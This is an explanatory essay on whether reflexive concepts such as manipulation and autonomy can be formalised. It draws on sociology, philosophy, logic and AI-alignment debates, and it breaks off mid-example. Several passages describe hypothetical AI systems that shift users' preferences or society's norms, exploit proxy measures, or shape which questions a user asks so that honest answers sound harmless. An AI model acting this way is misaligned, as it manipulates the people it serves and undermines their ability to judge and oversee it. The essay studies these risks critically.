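# Can self-influencing concepts such as manipulation and autonomy be formalised?

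## What is a reflexive concept, and what would it take to formalise one?

A concept, forecast or definition is reflexive if using it changes the thing it is about. When a central bank predicts inflation or a school labels a pupil gifted, the prediction or label may alter what happens next, because people hear it and act on it. An astronomer's prediction of an eclipse has no such effect on the eclipse. The sociologist W. I. Thomas stated the general idea: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) treats this as a basic theorem of the social sciences.

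Manipulation and autonomy are reflexive concepts, because whoever influences a person may also influence the wishes by which that person later judges the influence. This matters to anyone who wants to write these concepts into a law or a computer program. A formalisation is a definition in mathematics or logic that gives a verdict on each case without further human judgement. Some researchers think reflexive concepts cannot be formalised. Others reply that we can define them through the stable states of the loop between a concept and its effects, through game theory, or through the process by which a belief or wish came about. The answer depends largely on which loop they mean, since a concept can change its object in at least three ways.

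### Three ways for a concept to change its object

In Merton's parable, set in 1932, the Last National Bank is sound until a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011) breaks a bank run like this into steps. One depositor believes that the bank is insolvent and withdraws her money. Another sees the withdrawal, comes to believe the same and withdraws too. Each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to believe it, until the bank fails. Biggs's test for such a loop is a counterfactual: if the depositors had believed the bank sound, it would have survived. A bank that was insolvent all along would have failed even if they had believed it sound. Merton also noted the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that prevents it from coming true.

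Biggs reserves the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for cases in which at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is happening. He excludes the British habit of driving on the left, because every driver knows it depends on what other drivers do. Reflexivity is a wider concept that covers both kinds of case.

In a bank run, the forecast changes the outcome but not the meaning of "insolvent", so an accountant can still check whether the forecast came true. A forecaster who knows how people respond can sometimes allow for the response. Suppose that when she announces that x per cent of depositors will withdraw, 20 + 0.5x per cent of them do. This rule, which gives the outcome for each announcement, is the reaction function. If she announces 10, then 25 per cent withdraw and she is wrong. If she announces 40, she is right, because 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40. A value that the reaction function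 returns unchanged is called a fixed point, and a forecast equal to a fixed point is still true after everybody has heard it. Social scientists in the twentieth century disagreed about how often such forecasts exist.

When a recommender system, the software that picks the next video or post for a user, makes its choices, the standard for judging them can change. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe a system that chooses posts based on the user's current state and receives a reward after each choice. If the system maximises its total reward over time, it has an incentive to influence the user's future states so that later rewards are easier to get, for instance by making the user more predictable. This argument establishes only an incentive, and doesn't measure changes in any real audience's tastes. Carroll and colleagues also point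 out that a system may fail to act on the incentive because it lacks the data, training or capacity.

But suppose a system did act on it. A user who liked long documentaries in January prefers celebrity quarrels by December, and she rates her feed nine out of ten. By her January tastes, she would have rated it three. An observer could know everything she watched and still not know which rating should count, because the recommender has changed the tastes that produce the rating.

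A published definition can also change the practice that it defines. The FTC, the Federal Trade Commission that polices unfair selling in the United States, explained in a policy statement of 1980 why Congress had framed the governing statute in general terms. Legislators thought it impossible to draft a complete list of unfair practices that would not soon become outdated or leave loopholes. One of the practices in the case law makes their point easy to see: a company's servicemen took household furnaces apart and refused to put them together again until the owners agreed to buy. A list that named furnaces would have left a salesman free to try the water heater. (This is a legislature's expectation of evasion, and not a record of it.)

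These loops need separate treatment because an answer for one may not carry over to the others. A forecaster wants a fixed point, but with a recommender the fixed point may be the problem. A user's tastes can settle on what the system serves while the system serves what she has come to like, and her contentment does not prove that she wasn't manipulated. Keeping the list secret would hamper sellers, who cannot easily work around a list they have never read, but it would not help the recommender's user, whose tastes shift whether or not anyone has published a definition of manipulation.

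### Manipulation and autonomy

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with both coercion and rational persuasion, but they disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts into three families. On the first view, manipulation bypasses a person's reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. On the second, it is trickery that leads the target into a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or another faulty mental state; Iago's treatment of Othello is the stock example. On the third, it is pressure that stops short of coercion, such as emotional blackmail. As a working definition, manipulation is influence of any of these three kinds.

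Whether a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone is manipulating them depends on which of these accounts we use. The parent sees what is going on, so the nagging is not manipulation on an account that equates bypassing reason with hidden influence. The parent also need not believe anything false or feel anything inappropriate, so there is no obvious trick. But a parent who refuses loses some peace, so on the pressure account nagging is a clear case of manipulation. Broadening "bypassing reason" to cover every non-rational influence would include nagging, but it would also include showing people graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body and dressing up for a job interview, which few people would call manipulative.

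Some cases don't plainly fit any of the families. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* recounts one from the philosopher Moti Gorin. James stands to inherit a fortune from Jacques, and knows that Jacques would see no reason to live if God did not exist. James believes that God does not exist, and gives Jacques rational arguments for that conclusion. Jacques is persuaded and kills himself, as James hoped. James tells no lie and applies no pressure, and his plan depends on Jacques reasoning well. Anyone who shares Gorin's view that this is manipulation needs a further account of what makes it so.

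Autonomy is, roughly, governing oneself by wishes that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements into competency conditions, such as the capacity for rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which concern whether the wishes belong to the person. On many theories, this depends on whether she would endorse them on reflection, though some theories base it on how she came to have them. The entry also distinguishes basic autonomy, which any plausible account must grant to most adults, from an ideal that perhaps nobody attains. A formal definition has to aim at one or the other. If it set its threshold at the ideal, it would classify almost everyone as lacking autonomy, and on many views people who lack autonomy also lack protection against paternalism.

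Part of what philosophers mean by autonomy is independence from manipulation, and a common explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it undermines autonomy. Someone who formalises either concept in terms of the other still needs an independent account of one of them.

### Four standards for a definition

People who disagree about whether a concept can be formalised often mean different things by "formalised". A definition is *consistent* if it has a non-trivial model, meaning that all its clauses can hold together in some possible situation and it does not classify every case the same way. It is *adequate* if its classifications match considered human judgement, and *usable* if somebody can compute or measure what it refers to. It is *durable* if it stays adequate when people or systems optimise against it by searching for whatever scores best under its literal wording.

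*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) offers a definition of manipulation to test against these standards. It concerns language agents, meaning AI systems that act only by producing text. An agent's communication is manipulative if a human registers something from the agent and responds in a way that benefits the agent, either because something has bypassed the human's rational deliberation, because the human has adopted a faulty mental state, or because the human faces a penalty from the agent for not complying. The definition therefore combines the three families of accounts as alternatives.

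The definition is consistent. It covers a chatbot that threatens to break off contact unless the user does what benefits the chatbot, but not one that only reads out the weather forecast. By contrast, a rule under which an influence is manipulative exactly when that same rule does not class it as manipulative contradicts itself in every case.

Whether a definition is adequate depends on its purpose. Kenton and colleagues concede that their definition may be too broad, since it includes a joke that creates a false belief for a moment before the punchline, or a story that plays on the emotions. They accept this because, for safety, they would rather know about each such behaviour than miss some. That breadth is reasonable for a warning system but would be a poor fit for a criminal statute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that a precise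 definition can capture the everyday concept, but thinks an approximate one is enough for a legal right against the forms of manipulation that governments ought to regulate.

As for usability, Kenton and colleagues think one can often assess the benefit to the agent from its objective function, the quantity its designers trained it to maximise. Carroll and colleagues object that the objective alone is often not enough, because a model may pick up manipulative habits by imitating human text. It is harder still to establish whether something bypassed a person's deliberation. One could ask her whether she noticed the influence, but she may be mistaken about how the system works, and the question may prompt her to say yes.

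One threat to durability is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kenton and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a system to write summaries that would score highly on a learned model of human preferences. The resulting summaries scored highly on the model, but actual people rated them poorly. The experiment did not involve manipulation, but any measurable proxy for "bypassed deliberation" could be exploited in the same way.

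A definition can meet some of these standards and fail others. A list of banned sales tactics is consistent and usable, and perhaps adequate on the day it appears, but it is not durable because sellers can switch to tactics it omits. The FTC's own test of unfair injury is more durable. It requires that the injury be substantial, that benefits to consumers or competition not outweigh it, and that consumers had no reasonable way to avoid it. This general wording leaves few loopholes, but commissioners and judges have to decide what is substantial and what is reasonable, so the test is not a formalisation.

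### Vagueness, values and the two kinds of barrier

Vagueness and questions of value can cause difficulties that are easily blamed on reflexivity. "Heap" is vague because one grain of sand is not a heap and a million piled grains are, yet no single grain makes the difference. It is not reflexive, because calling a pile a heap does not change it. Suppose a town then defines a heap as 10,000 grains or more and taxes every heap, so builders start to leave piles of 9,999. The concept is now exact, but it has also become reflexive, because the tax gives people a reason to respond to it. How large a heap the town should tolerate is a separate question that depends on what the residents value, and neither a precise definition nor the builders' compliance would answer it.

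One can deal with vagueness by stipulating a boundary or reporting degrees, and with dependence on values by stating whose values the definition uses. Neither remedy stops builders from adapting to the definition.

Manipulation and autonomy have all of these problems. Felicia Ackerman argues that "manipulation" is vague in a compound way because it is connected with deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and other features, none of them sufficient and no single one necessary. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most sophisticated defence of this position, places influences on a continuum without clear boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls autonomy "essentially contested", as are many concepts central to moral and political debate. These are serious objections to a tidy definition, but they would apply equally if nobody ever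 reacted to the definition, so they cannot show that reflexivity makes formalisation impossible.

Calling a formalisation "impossible" can mean that there is a barrier in principle or only in practice. An in-principle barrier exists where no definition of a stated class can meet a stated standard, however much knowledge and computing power is available. A practical barrier exists where some definition does meet the standard, but finding, computing, measuring or enforcing it is hard. In arithmetic, for example, no fraction gives 2 when multiplied by itself, so no computer will ever find one. This in-principle barrier applies only to fractions, since the real numbers include a square root of 2. Factoring can face a practical barrier, because every whole number above 1 has prime factors, but finding them may be infeasible for a number thousands of digits long.

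The claim that nobody can formalise manipulation is therefore incomplete until whoever makes it specifies a class of definitions and a standard of adequacy. Ackerman and Cohen specify both when they hold that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions is adequate. A definition that returned a degree instead of a yes or no would fall outside that class, and Cohen's continuum leaves room for one. The legislators' worry about lists can be read as the claim that no finite list of tactics will stay adequate over time. If sellers can always invent a harmful tactic that is not on the list, this is a limit in principle, but it does not apply to a definition based on injury, whatever the tactic. Carroll and colleagues' complaint that current notions of manipulation are too vague to implement or hard to carry from one domain to another concerns the usability of existing definitions, which better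 measurement might improve. The many counterexamples in the philosophical literature are weaker evidence than they look, since we could see the same pattern whether no adequate definition exists or nobody has yet found it.

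## Why do some hold that manipulation and autonomy cannot be formalised?

Ackerman and Cohen doubt that manipulation has an exact definition, because the everyday concept is vague. Other sceptics would still have doubts even if someone made the concept precise. They include researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and an older school of social theorists who were not thinking about machines. Only some of their reasons concern reflexivity.

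### Explaining and manipulating with the same truths

Suppose a surgeon has ten minutes to tell a patient about an operation that cures 90 people in 100 and leaves the other 10 in worse pain. She rounds the figures, leaves out the rarer complications and starts with what she thinks matters most. A colleague who earns a fee for each operation also rounds, omits and picks a starting point, and he need not say anything false either. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, thinks that an AI system explaining something to a less informed person is in the same position. He therefore doubts that anyone can specify manipulation in a way that helps to rule it out. His argument goes like this:

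1. Almost any AI system has a reason to influence people, because its goal depends on what they do or, if its purpose is to make them happy, on their states of mind.
2. Nobody can explain a complicated matter to a less informed listener without simplifying, leaving things out, and choosing an order and an emphasis.
3. A manipulator does all of this too, and can do it while telling only truths, or even the whole truth in a well-chosen order.
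4. So neither the truth of the statements nor the techniques separate explanation from manipulation. The only difference left is whether the listener ends up with a better understanding.
5. Designers who reward a system for that result give it a reason to bring about a chosen state of mind by whatever means work, although people ordinarily judge manipulation by its means.
6. Therefore no definition based on truth, technique or resulting understanding lets designers forbid manipulation and leave explanation alone.

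This argument can be turned into a proof for a narrow class of definitions. Suppose the two surgeons say exactly the same words to the same patient, but one is manipulating her and the other is explaining. A definition based only on the words and the patient must classify both surgeons the same way, so it is wrong about one of them. But the surgeons still choose their words differently. If the hospital paid a fee for advising against surgery, only the manipulator would rearrange his facts. A definition that included this difference could tell them apart, and Armstrong gives no argument that such a definition must fail.

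His point about rewards also needs qualifying, since a teacher who wants a class to understand fractions is aiming at a state of mind, and nobody calls that manipulation. The point is more persuasive when the result is good but the means are bad. For example, a tutoring program might get a boy through his fractions test by making him afraid of losing its friendship. Because he does understand fractions better, a definition based on understanding would not count this as manipulation, though most people would.

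Reflexivity becomes a problem only when somebody has to measure the understanding. An examiner can test the boy on fractions with an answer key, because the right answers don't depend on how the program affects him. It is harder to say whether a voter understands an election better after a month of talking to a chatbot, because the standard depends partly on her own sense of what matters, which the chatbot may have influenced. Armstrong's other premises depend on limited attention and unequal knowledge, so they would hold even for listeners whose wishes never changed.

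Armstrong draws a parallel with "low impact", the idea that an AI system should do its job while changing little else. He thinks no fully general definition of low impact can be neutral about values. For any action, one can invent a utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) that gives −1 if the system takes that action and 0 if it doesn't. The action is then the worst available by that score, so no action has a low impact by every possible score. A critic objected that no action is friendly by every possible score either, yet an action can be friendly to us. Armstrong answered that in his experience one needs human values to decide which scores are reasonable. The critic thought a broad set of crude scores, such as the number of blue pixels the system sees, would be enough. If Armstrong is right, a definition has to state whose values it uses, which is a different problem from a loop.

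Armstrong presents all this as his current feeling. He thinks designers can still ban some extreme practices, and that a system whose values are close to ours will have less need to manipulate us.

### The intuition of free will

Steven Byrnes (2026) makes a broader argument in his post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. An ontology here is the set of things that a way of thinking takes to exist. Byrnes works on the safety of future AI systems that would learn and form motives roughly as a human brain does. In the post, he looks for a "True Name" for manipulation. Alignment researchers use this term for a formal definition that keeps capturing the intended concept even when a powerful system optimises against it, so a True Name would be both adequate and durable.

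He wants a definition of manipulation because he worries that social norms could drift slowly. Suppose a system strongly desires a universe full of blissful matter and also desires to follow social norms. It could satisfy both desires if the norms gradually shifted towards approving of its plan, and its own conversations with people could shift them. A definition that did not change with the norms might prevent this.

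In his view, the everyday concept can't be formalised because of what people assume about free will. We think of a person's will as an uncaused source of action. If Bob deceives Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we feel that the action came from Bob's will and that Ahmed was his instrument. For the same reason, we blame someone who tricks another person into robbing a bank. Any cause we discover behind a choice seems to make it less free. A man who learns that his empty stomach is releasing ghrelin, a hunger hormone, may feel that the hormone is partly controlling him.

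From here the argument has two stages:

1. By the everyday concept, Bob manipulates Ahmed when Ahmed's action originates in Bob's free will and not in Ahmed's own.
2. The everyday concept treats free will as an origin without causes.
3. People's choices, and even their deepest wishes, do have causes in their bodies, their circumstances and other people.
4. The better a system models people, the more of these causes it represents and the less use it has for an uncaused origin.
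5. A system's aims attach to the concepts that it uses to plan.
6. So the aim of not manipulating people, in the everyday sense, constrains a system less as its model of them improves.
7. No formal substitute that anyone has proposed separates good counsel from manipulation in a way that would help.
8. So manipulation probably has no True Name, or at least none that is useful for alignment.

Byrnes illustrates the first stage with the moon, which seems to follow him when he is out at night. This illusion wouldn't stop him from calculating lunar trajectories at NASA, because he would rely on physics and ignore how the moon looks. A system that is good at predicting people might similarly ignore the idea of free will, and with it the idea of manipulation. He finds little comfort in how people behave. Those who learn to influence others mostly make full use of the skill and call it inspiration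 or leadership, which is why *How to Win Friends and Influence People* has "influence" in its title instead of "manipulate".

The premises about free will have nothing to do with reflexivity, since they would be just as true if Ahmed's wishes never changed. Reflexivity comes in with the post's observation that people are still finding out what they want in the long run, so anyone who talks to them may help to settle it. By contrast, a system that wanted only paper clips would have a simple reason to protect its goal, because there would be fewer paper clips if it stopped wanting them. Values also play a part, since people tend to call an influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

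A concept can be formalised even if a false belief lies behind it. Astronomers can define sunrise precisely, although people once believed that the sun went round the earth. Byrnes accepts the general point, and notes that many concepts of intuitive physics correspond, if imperfectly, to exact ones. His premises about free will give a reason to wonder whether manipulation has an exact counterpart, but his conclusion that it has none is a guess, based mainly on the failure of the proposals he reviews. These include definitions based on game theory, on people's power to achieve their goals, and on what a person would have wanted if the system had done nothing. He can't define a sock mathematically but is almost certain that somebody could, whereas he considers it an open question whether anybody could define manipulation. He also leaves open whether a True Name doesn't exist or merely wouldn't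 be useful.

### Can one do without free will?

One commenter on the post defined deceptive manipulation without mentioning free will. Under this definition, A deceptively manipulates H if A tells H falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give H false beliefs, and H acts on those beliefs in a way that furthers A's preferences. Someone who knew every cause of Ahmed's action could still say that Bob manipulated him, because the definition requires only that one of those causes was a false belief that Bob planted. Another commenter made a similar case for "wanting". In control theory, a system controls for something if it pushes an error signal towards zero. A thermostat does this with the gap between the actual temperature and its setting, even though everything it does has a cause.

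Byrnes replied that an everyday concept can be incoherent even when a similar, well-defined concept captures many of its connotations, and that arguing over whether people "really" meant the well-defined one is pointless. He also said he had discussed free will partly to get readers to consider that manipulation might have no True Name. This comes close to conceding that the free-will premises can't establish his conclusion by themselves.

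But the commenter's definition covers only deception, and it takes H's preferences as given. Suppose Bob doesn't lie to Ahmed about the button but spends a year getting him to love pressing it. Ahmed has no false belief about what the button does, and he acts on his own preferences when he presses it. A definition that doesn't rely on free will may therefore work for deception but fail when the manipulator changes someone's preferences, which is the case that raises the reflexive difficulty.

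### Do the parts of a mind manipulate each other?

A more ambitious reply gives a reason to think that non-manipulation does have a True Name. It seems to come from John Wentworth, whose discussion of True Names Byrnes cites: other commenters refer to "John's argument", and Wentworth had earlier published a version of it with David Lorell. The reply has these steps:

1. A general intelligence solves large problems by splitting them into smaller ones, each with its own subgoal.
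2. A part of the mind working on one subgoal could sometimes do better by overwriting the subgoals of other parts, so that they worked for it instead.
3. If the parts did this all the time, the mind could not solve complicated problems.
4. Powerful general intelligence is possible.
5. So there must be some way for the parts of a mind to avoid manipulating each other, and perhaps minds of many designs arrive at the same one.

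Wentworth admits that this shows only that the constraint exists, not what it is.

Byrnes tested the argument with the example of someone who has a wet wool sweater and wants to wear it in ten minutes. The dryer's hottest setting would dry it in time but shrink it. Byrnes asked why the part of the mind that deals with drying doesn't delete the goal of looking nice, and answered that the mind has no such separate parts. We concentrate on the dryer while keeping our other goals at the back of our minds. Wentworth replied that the drying part would have no reason to delete the other goal, but would pull attention away from it. People do often get so caught up in a subtask that they forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed that this happens, but thinks that people notice the failure later and learn from it. The only lesson he sees for AI is that the system should keep its supervisor's wishes in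 mind and learn from its mistakes, which many people already take as the default plan.

Minds might also avoid the problem without any concept of manipulation. One commenter suggested that a part of a mind can be harmless because its options are limited. When someone plans a trip to the shop, her options include turning left at the lights but not brainwashing herself to want nothing except the shop. If minds work like this, we would learn how to restrict options by studying them, but we might learn nothing about what manipulation is. That would be of limited use for a system whose job is to talk freely with people.

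It is also unclear whether the argument carries over from the parts of one mind to separate people. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses the example of chefs whose subgoals all serve their restaurant's success. Max Harms, who writes as Raelifin, objected that chefs who know they share a goal will want to coordinate anyway. Wentworth and Lorell themselves note that such a chef might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. They hope to extend the idea through things that are useful for almost any goal, which they suppose in the restaurant are clean plates, empty counter space and money. But a chef could leave the taxi driver's money alone and still change what the driver wants to spend it on.

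### Is human judgement good enough?

Some commenters would accept something weaker than a True Name. One agrees that no sharp line separates manipulation from helpful information, because people's long-term goals aren't well defined, but he thinks people can judge individual cases well enough. A user could tell a system not to influence her in ways she would consider manipulative, and to ask her about borderline cases. Another commenter points out that some cases are clear, since people who hire a therapist or life coach consent to the influence. The reply is that quite a few of these clients later feel manipulated.

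Suppose a system follows the user's instructions but also has some preference for a future full of pink ponies. A critic expected it to find ways of promoting ponies that the user would call manipulation today but would not once under its influence. The defender of human judgement replied that if an honest system can talk her into ponies, then she likes ponies, and that she can always ask it what it is doing. The critic answered that the system could influence which questions she thinks of, arrange for somebody else to ask, or plan its conduct in advance so that the honest answer sounds harmless.

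An influence can change the person who judges it. Byrnes suggests that people should ideally judge an influence beforehand, because someone who has been brainwashed will be happy about it afterwards. Judging beforehand stops the influence from affecting how they judge it, but earlier influences may already have changed them.

Some would rely on human judgement in each case instead of formalising these concepts. They accept much of the sceptics' conclusion but don't think it matters very much. Byrnes agrees that this approach amounts to giving up on a True Name. He is unsure whether it would be safe, because a system that can gradually shift a culture can also shift the human judgement meant to restrain the system.

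### Concepts without a fixed core

If people can draw the line in each case but can't write it down, perhaps nobody should try to write it down once for all cases. This is roughly the view of Groundless, a research group that works on "live theory", an approach developed by the researcher Sahil. The group explains it with an email to conference guests. The old way is to write a template with a blank for each guest's first name. With a language model, the organiser can instead describe what the email should achieve, and the model writes a different one for each guest. Groundless would like theories to work like this too, with informal "theory-prompts" in place of equations. As an argument against formalisation, the view has these steps:

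1. A formal theory carries an insight from one situation to another by keeping what the situations have in common and using variables for the rest.
2. For concepts such as deception, what the situations have in common doesn't settle the cases, and no fixed set of variables captures everything else that matters.
3. So no single formalism is adequate for these concepts in every situation.
4. AI systems will be able to adapt informal statements to each situation cheaply, so insights can spread without a single formalism.

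A concept can depend on context and still be definable. A tall jockey may be short for a basketball player, and a definition of "tall" can allow for this with a variable for the comparison group. Live theory needs the stronger claim that no fixed set of variables would be enough. Groundless asserts that nobody can define a single formalism for deception, but offers no proof.

The proposed remedy also casts doubt on the claim in its most general form. A language model whose settings, prompt and random choices are all fixed is a mathematical function from text to text. If it sorted cases of deception as well as thoughtful people do, it would be a formalisation, though its billions of numbers would not be readable as a definition. The claim is more plausible if it is only about short formulas that people can understand. Defenders of live theory could reply that people should keep rewriting the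 prompts, so that the function is never final. But the obstacle to formalisation would then be that situations change over time, rather than that they differ from one another.

Reflexivity has little to do with this argument. Bluffing is acceptable in poker and seriously wrong in a pharmacy, and this would be true even if no player or patient had ever heard a definition of deception. Adapting to the context also doesn't make an influence benign, since a good con artist adapts his story to each victim. Groundless counts unfairness as a lack of sensitivity, so the "sensitivity" it recommends includes some concern for the person, which is a value that information about the context cannot supply.

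### People who interpret themselves

In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), Charles Taylor, a philosopher in the interpretive tradition of social science, argued that people interpret themselves and that what they feel and want depends partly on these interpretations. Their feelings and wants can therefore change when their interpretations do. Suppose a woman regards her manager's daily advice as mentoring and later comes to see it as control. The feeling itself changes from gratitude to resentment, and she wants different things from him.

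One of Taylor's examples is negotiation, which we think of as bargaining between separate parties with their own aims. Traditional Japanese villages, as he describes them, valued unanimous decisions so highly that openly opposed parties would have meant the consensus had broken down. A definition of autonomy as the power to press one's own claims against others would suit our society much better than those villages.

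In *New Rules of Sociological Method* (1976), the sociologist Anthony Giddens used the term "double hermeneutic" for the two-way exchange of concepts between sociologists and the people they study. Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation. Unlike physicists, sociologists interpret people who already have an understanding of their own lives and who may adopt the sociologists' concepts. Giddens gives the example of marriage in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990). People considering marriage today know that divorce is common, and this may affect whether they marry and what they do about their property. The philosopher Ian Hacking described related "looping effects" in the classification of people.

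Neither Taylor nor Giddens was writing about formal definitions of manipulation, but one can build an argument from their ideas:

1. What a person wants, and whether she sees an influence as an intrusion, depends partly on the concepts through which she understands herself.
2. People take over concepts that experts and institutions apply to them, and they change as a result.
3. Some of their new ways of understanding themselves use concepts that nobody could have stated beforehand.
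4. The author of a formal definition has to fix its vocabulary when writing it.
5. So no formal definition of manipulation or autonomy is certain to stay adequate.

Reflexivity is central here, since people change in response to the concepts that others apply to them. The premise about unforeseeable concepts is more general, because a new religion or technology could change how people see themselves even if no expert had ever described those people.

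Taylor's and Giddens's conclusions about what is possible in principle concerned predictions and laws, not definitions. Taylor thought that the human sciences could not predict as the natural sciences do, and would understand much only after the event. Giddens denied in *The Constitution of Society* (1984) that there could be universal laws of social life, because the conditions behind any regularity may change as people learn about it. A definition doesn't have to predict anything. For example, even if couples respond to the divorce rate, a court clerk can still count divorces in the same way.

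A definition can also refer to people's wishes without listing them. "The tallest person in the room" still picks someone out as people come and go. In the same way, "an influence that she would reject if she understood how it worked" can apply to wishes that nobody has thought of yet. Taylor could answer that people may also come to see understanding and rejecting differently, and the definition would then need revising. His argument gives good reason to expect new concepts, but not to expect that they will always change the few concepts a given definition depends on.

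## Does circularity alone make a concept undefinable?

Taylor's argument depends on how people change. One can also argue from logic alone that a concept that appears in its own definition has no definite content, so nobody can formalise it. Manipulation looks like such a concept. We want to judge an influence by a person's own wishes, but a wish hardly seems her own if somebody manipulated her into it. Logicians have studied circular definitions like this for about a century, mostly using the word "true" as their example.

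### The liar

If the sentence "This sentence is not true" is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it is true. The logician Alfred Tarski turned this old puzzle into a theorem in the 1930s. A language is classical if each of its sentences is either true or false and none is both. A truth predicate for the language is a word "true" that fits this pattern for every sentence: "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

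Suppose a classical language contains its own truth predicate and can form a sentence L that amounts to "L is not true". By the pattern, L is true if and only if L is not true, which is a contradiction. So no classical language that can form L contains its own truth predicate. Any language that can express ordinary arithmetic can form such a sentence, because we can number its sentences and treat claims about the numbers as claims about the sentences.

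Tarski's theorem doesn't rule out defining truth for a language within a richer one, and Tarski himself did this for a wide class of formal languages. One can define truth for arithmetic within set theory, for example. The theorem also depends on the pattern that ties "true" to every sentence of the language. No similar pattern holds for "manipulative", so the theorem doesn't carry over to it directly.

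Nor is a loop always harmful. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each make one remark:

- Alice: "Bob's remark is true or Carol's remark is true."
- Bob: "Alice's remark is true."
- Carol: "Alice's remark is not true."

Each remark depends on the others, but only one assignment of truth values works. If Alice's remark were not true, Carol's would be true, which would make Alice's true. So Alice and Bob are right and Carol is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) formalises this example and concludes that Tarski was "not quite right" to think that every classical language with self-reference and its own truth predicate must be inconsistent. A language has two acceptable truth predicates if its only odd sentence is "This sentence is true", which can be true or false without contradiction, and none if its only odd sentence is the liar.

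### Kripke's construction

In 1975 the philosopher Saul Kripke dropped the requirement that every sentence be true or false. His method works out the meaning of "true" in rounds. Consider four sentences:

- S: Snow is white.
- A: S is true.
- B: A is true or L is true.
- L: L is not true.

At the start, we haven't decided which sentences the word "true" applies to. In round 1 we can still settle S, because we can check it by looking at snow. In round 2 we know that S is true, so A is true. In round 3 we know that A is true, so B is true, because an "or" sentence needs only one true half. L never gets a value, because it could get one only after it already had one. Round 4 changes nothing, so we have reached a fixed point.

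Each round can add verdicts but never withdraws one, so the process must reach a point where another round adds nothing, although this may take infinitely many rounds if the language has infinitely many sentences. Kripke called the result the least fixed point, because every other fixed point includes all its verdicts. "This sentence is true" has no value in the least fixed point, but it is true in some larger fixed points and false in others.

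The method has drawbacks. Alice, Bob and Carol's remarks get no truth value, because the value of each depends on another, even though ordinary reasoning can work out whether each is true. We also can't truly say within the language that L is not true, even though L has no value, because "L is not true" is L itself. Kripke accepted that we have to say it from outside the language, which brings back part of Tarski's hierarchy of languages. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes approaches like Kripke's as the new orthodoxy.

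### Running a circular definition

Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta independently developed a rival approach, the revision theory of truth, which keeps the two values true and false. We guess which sentences are true, work out which would be true if the guess were right, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. Whatever we first guess about Alice, Bob and Carol, after three rounds we have the right answer, which no longer changes. The liar sentence changes value in every round.

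Gupta and Nuel Belnap extended this approach to definitions in general. According to Orilia and Varzi's *Truth and Circular Definitions*, the basic thesis of Gupta and Belnap's 1993 book is that many central concepts are inherently circular, so the standard theory of definitions can't fully account for them. A circular definition gives a rule for revising any guess about the concept's extension (the set of things it applies to), rather than giving the extension all at once.

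We can try this on a toy definition of manipulation. Suppose a regulator defines an influence on a person as manipulative if and only if it conflicts with a wish of hers that did not come from a manipulative influence. The last clause excludes wishes planted by manipulation, which shouldn't count, but it also makes the definition circular.

Nora is subject to three influences. A phone game keeps her up until two in the morning, which conflicts with her old wish to sleep, a wish that no influence produced. Her friend urges her to delete the game, which conflicts only with her craving to play it, and the craving came from the game. Finally, a lecturer persuades her that nobody should take their wishes from a lecturer, so the lecture conflicts only with the wish that it produced. If we start by guessing that none of these is manipulative, the rule gives:

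| Manipulative? | Guess | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Friend's advice | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Lecture | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The friend's advice counts as manipulative in round 1 because we do not yet know that the game is manipulative. By round 2 we know this, so we disregard the craving. The verdicts on the game and the friend settle whatever we guess at the start, but the verdict on the lecture never settles, as with the liar sentence. Kripke's method gives the same verdicts on the game and the friend, and none on the lecture.

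A pair of influences can also support two answers. Suppose a recruiter for a sect makes Nora want to avoid outsiders, and a counsellor makes her want to be free of the sect, and neither influence conflicts with any other wish of hers. If the recruiter is manipulative, his wish doesn't count against the counsellor, so the counsellor is not manipulative and her wish does count against the recruiter. The reverse is equally consistent. Starting from either answer, the revision rule stays there, but if we start by guessing that neither is manipulative, it alternates between both and neither. (Choosing between several consistent answers is a problem of its own.)

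Whether the regulator's definition leads to a paradox therefore depends on what Nora does. If she never goes to the lecture, the definition is consistent, and nobody could discover the problem from its wording alone. If she does go, the regulator can still rule, as a precaution, that unsettled cases count as manipulative.

The toy definition is inadequate for reasons unrelated to its circularity. It would classify a doctor's honest advice to give up cheese as manipulative if the patient likes cheese. A non-circular definition that counted all conflicting wishes would have the same fault.

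### Beliefs about beliefs

Game theorists also face circularity. What Ann should do may depend on what she thinks Bob believes, including what he believes about her beliefs, and so on without end. In the 1960s the economist John Harsanyi introduced type spaces to handle this. Siniscalchi's *Epistemic Game Theory* (2007) describes them as a simple and economical way to represent these hierarchies of beliefs. A player's type is a label that stands for her beliefs about the world and about the other players' types.

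For example, suppose Ann and Bob are bidding for an oilfield that is either rich or dry. Ann has one type, and Bob is either an optimist or a pessimist:

- Ann gives probability 0.8 to "the field is rich and Bob is an optimist" and 0.2 to "the field is dry and Bob is a pessimist".
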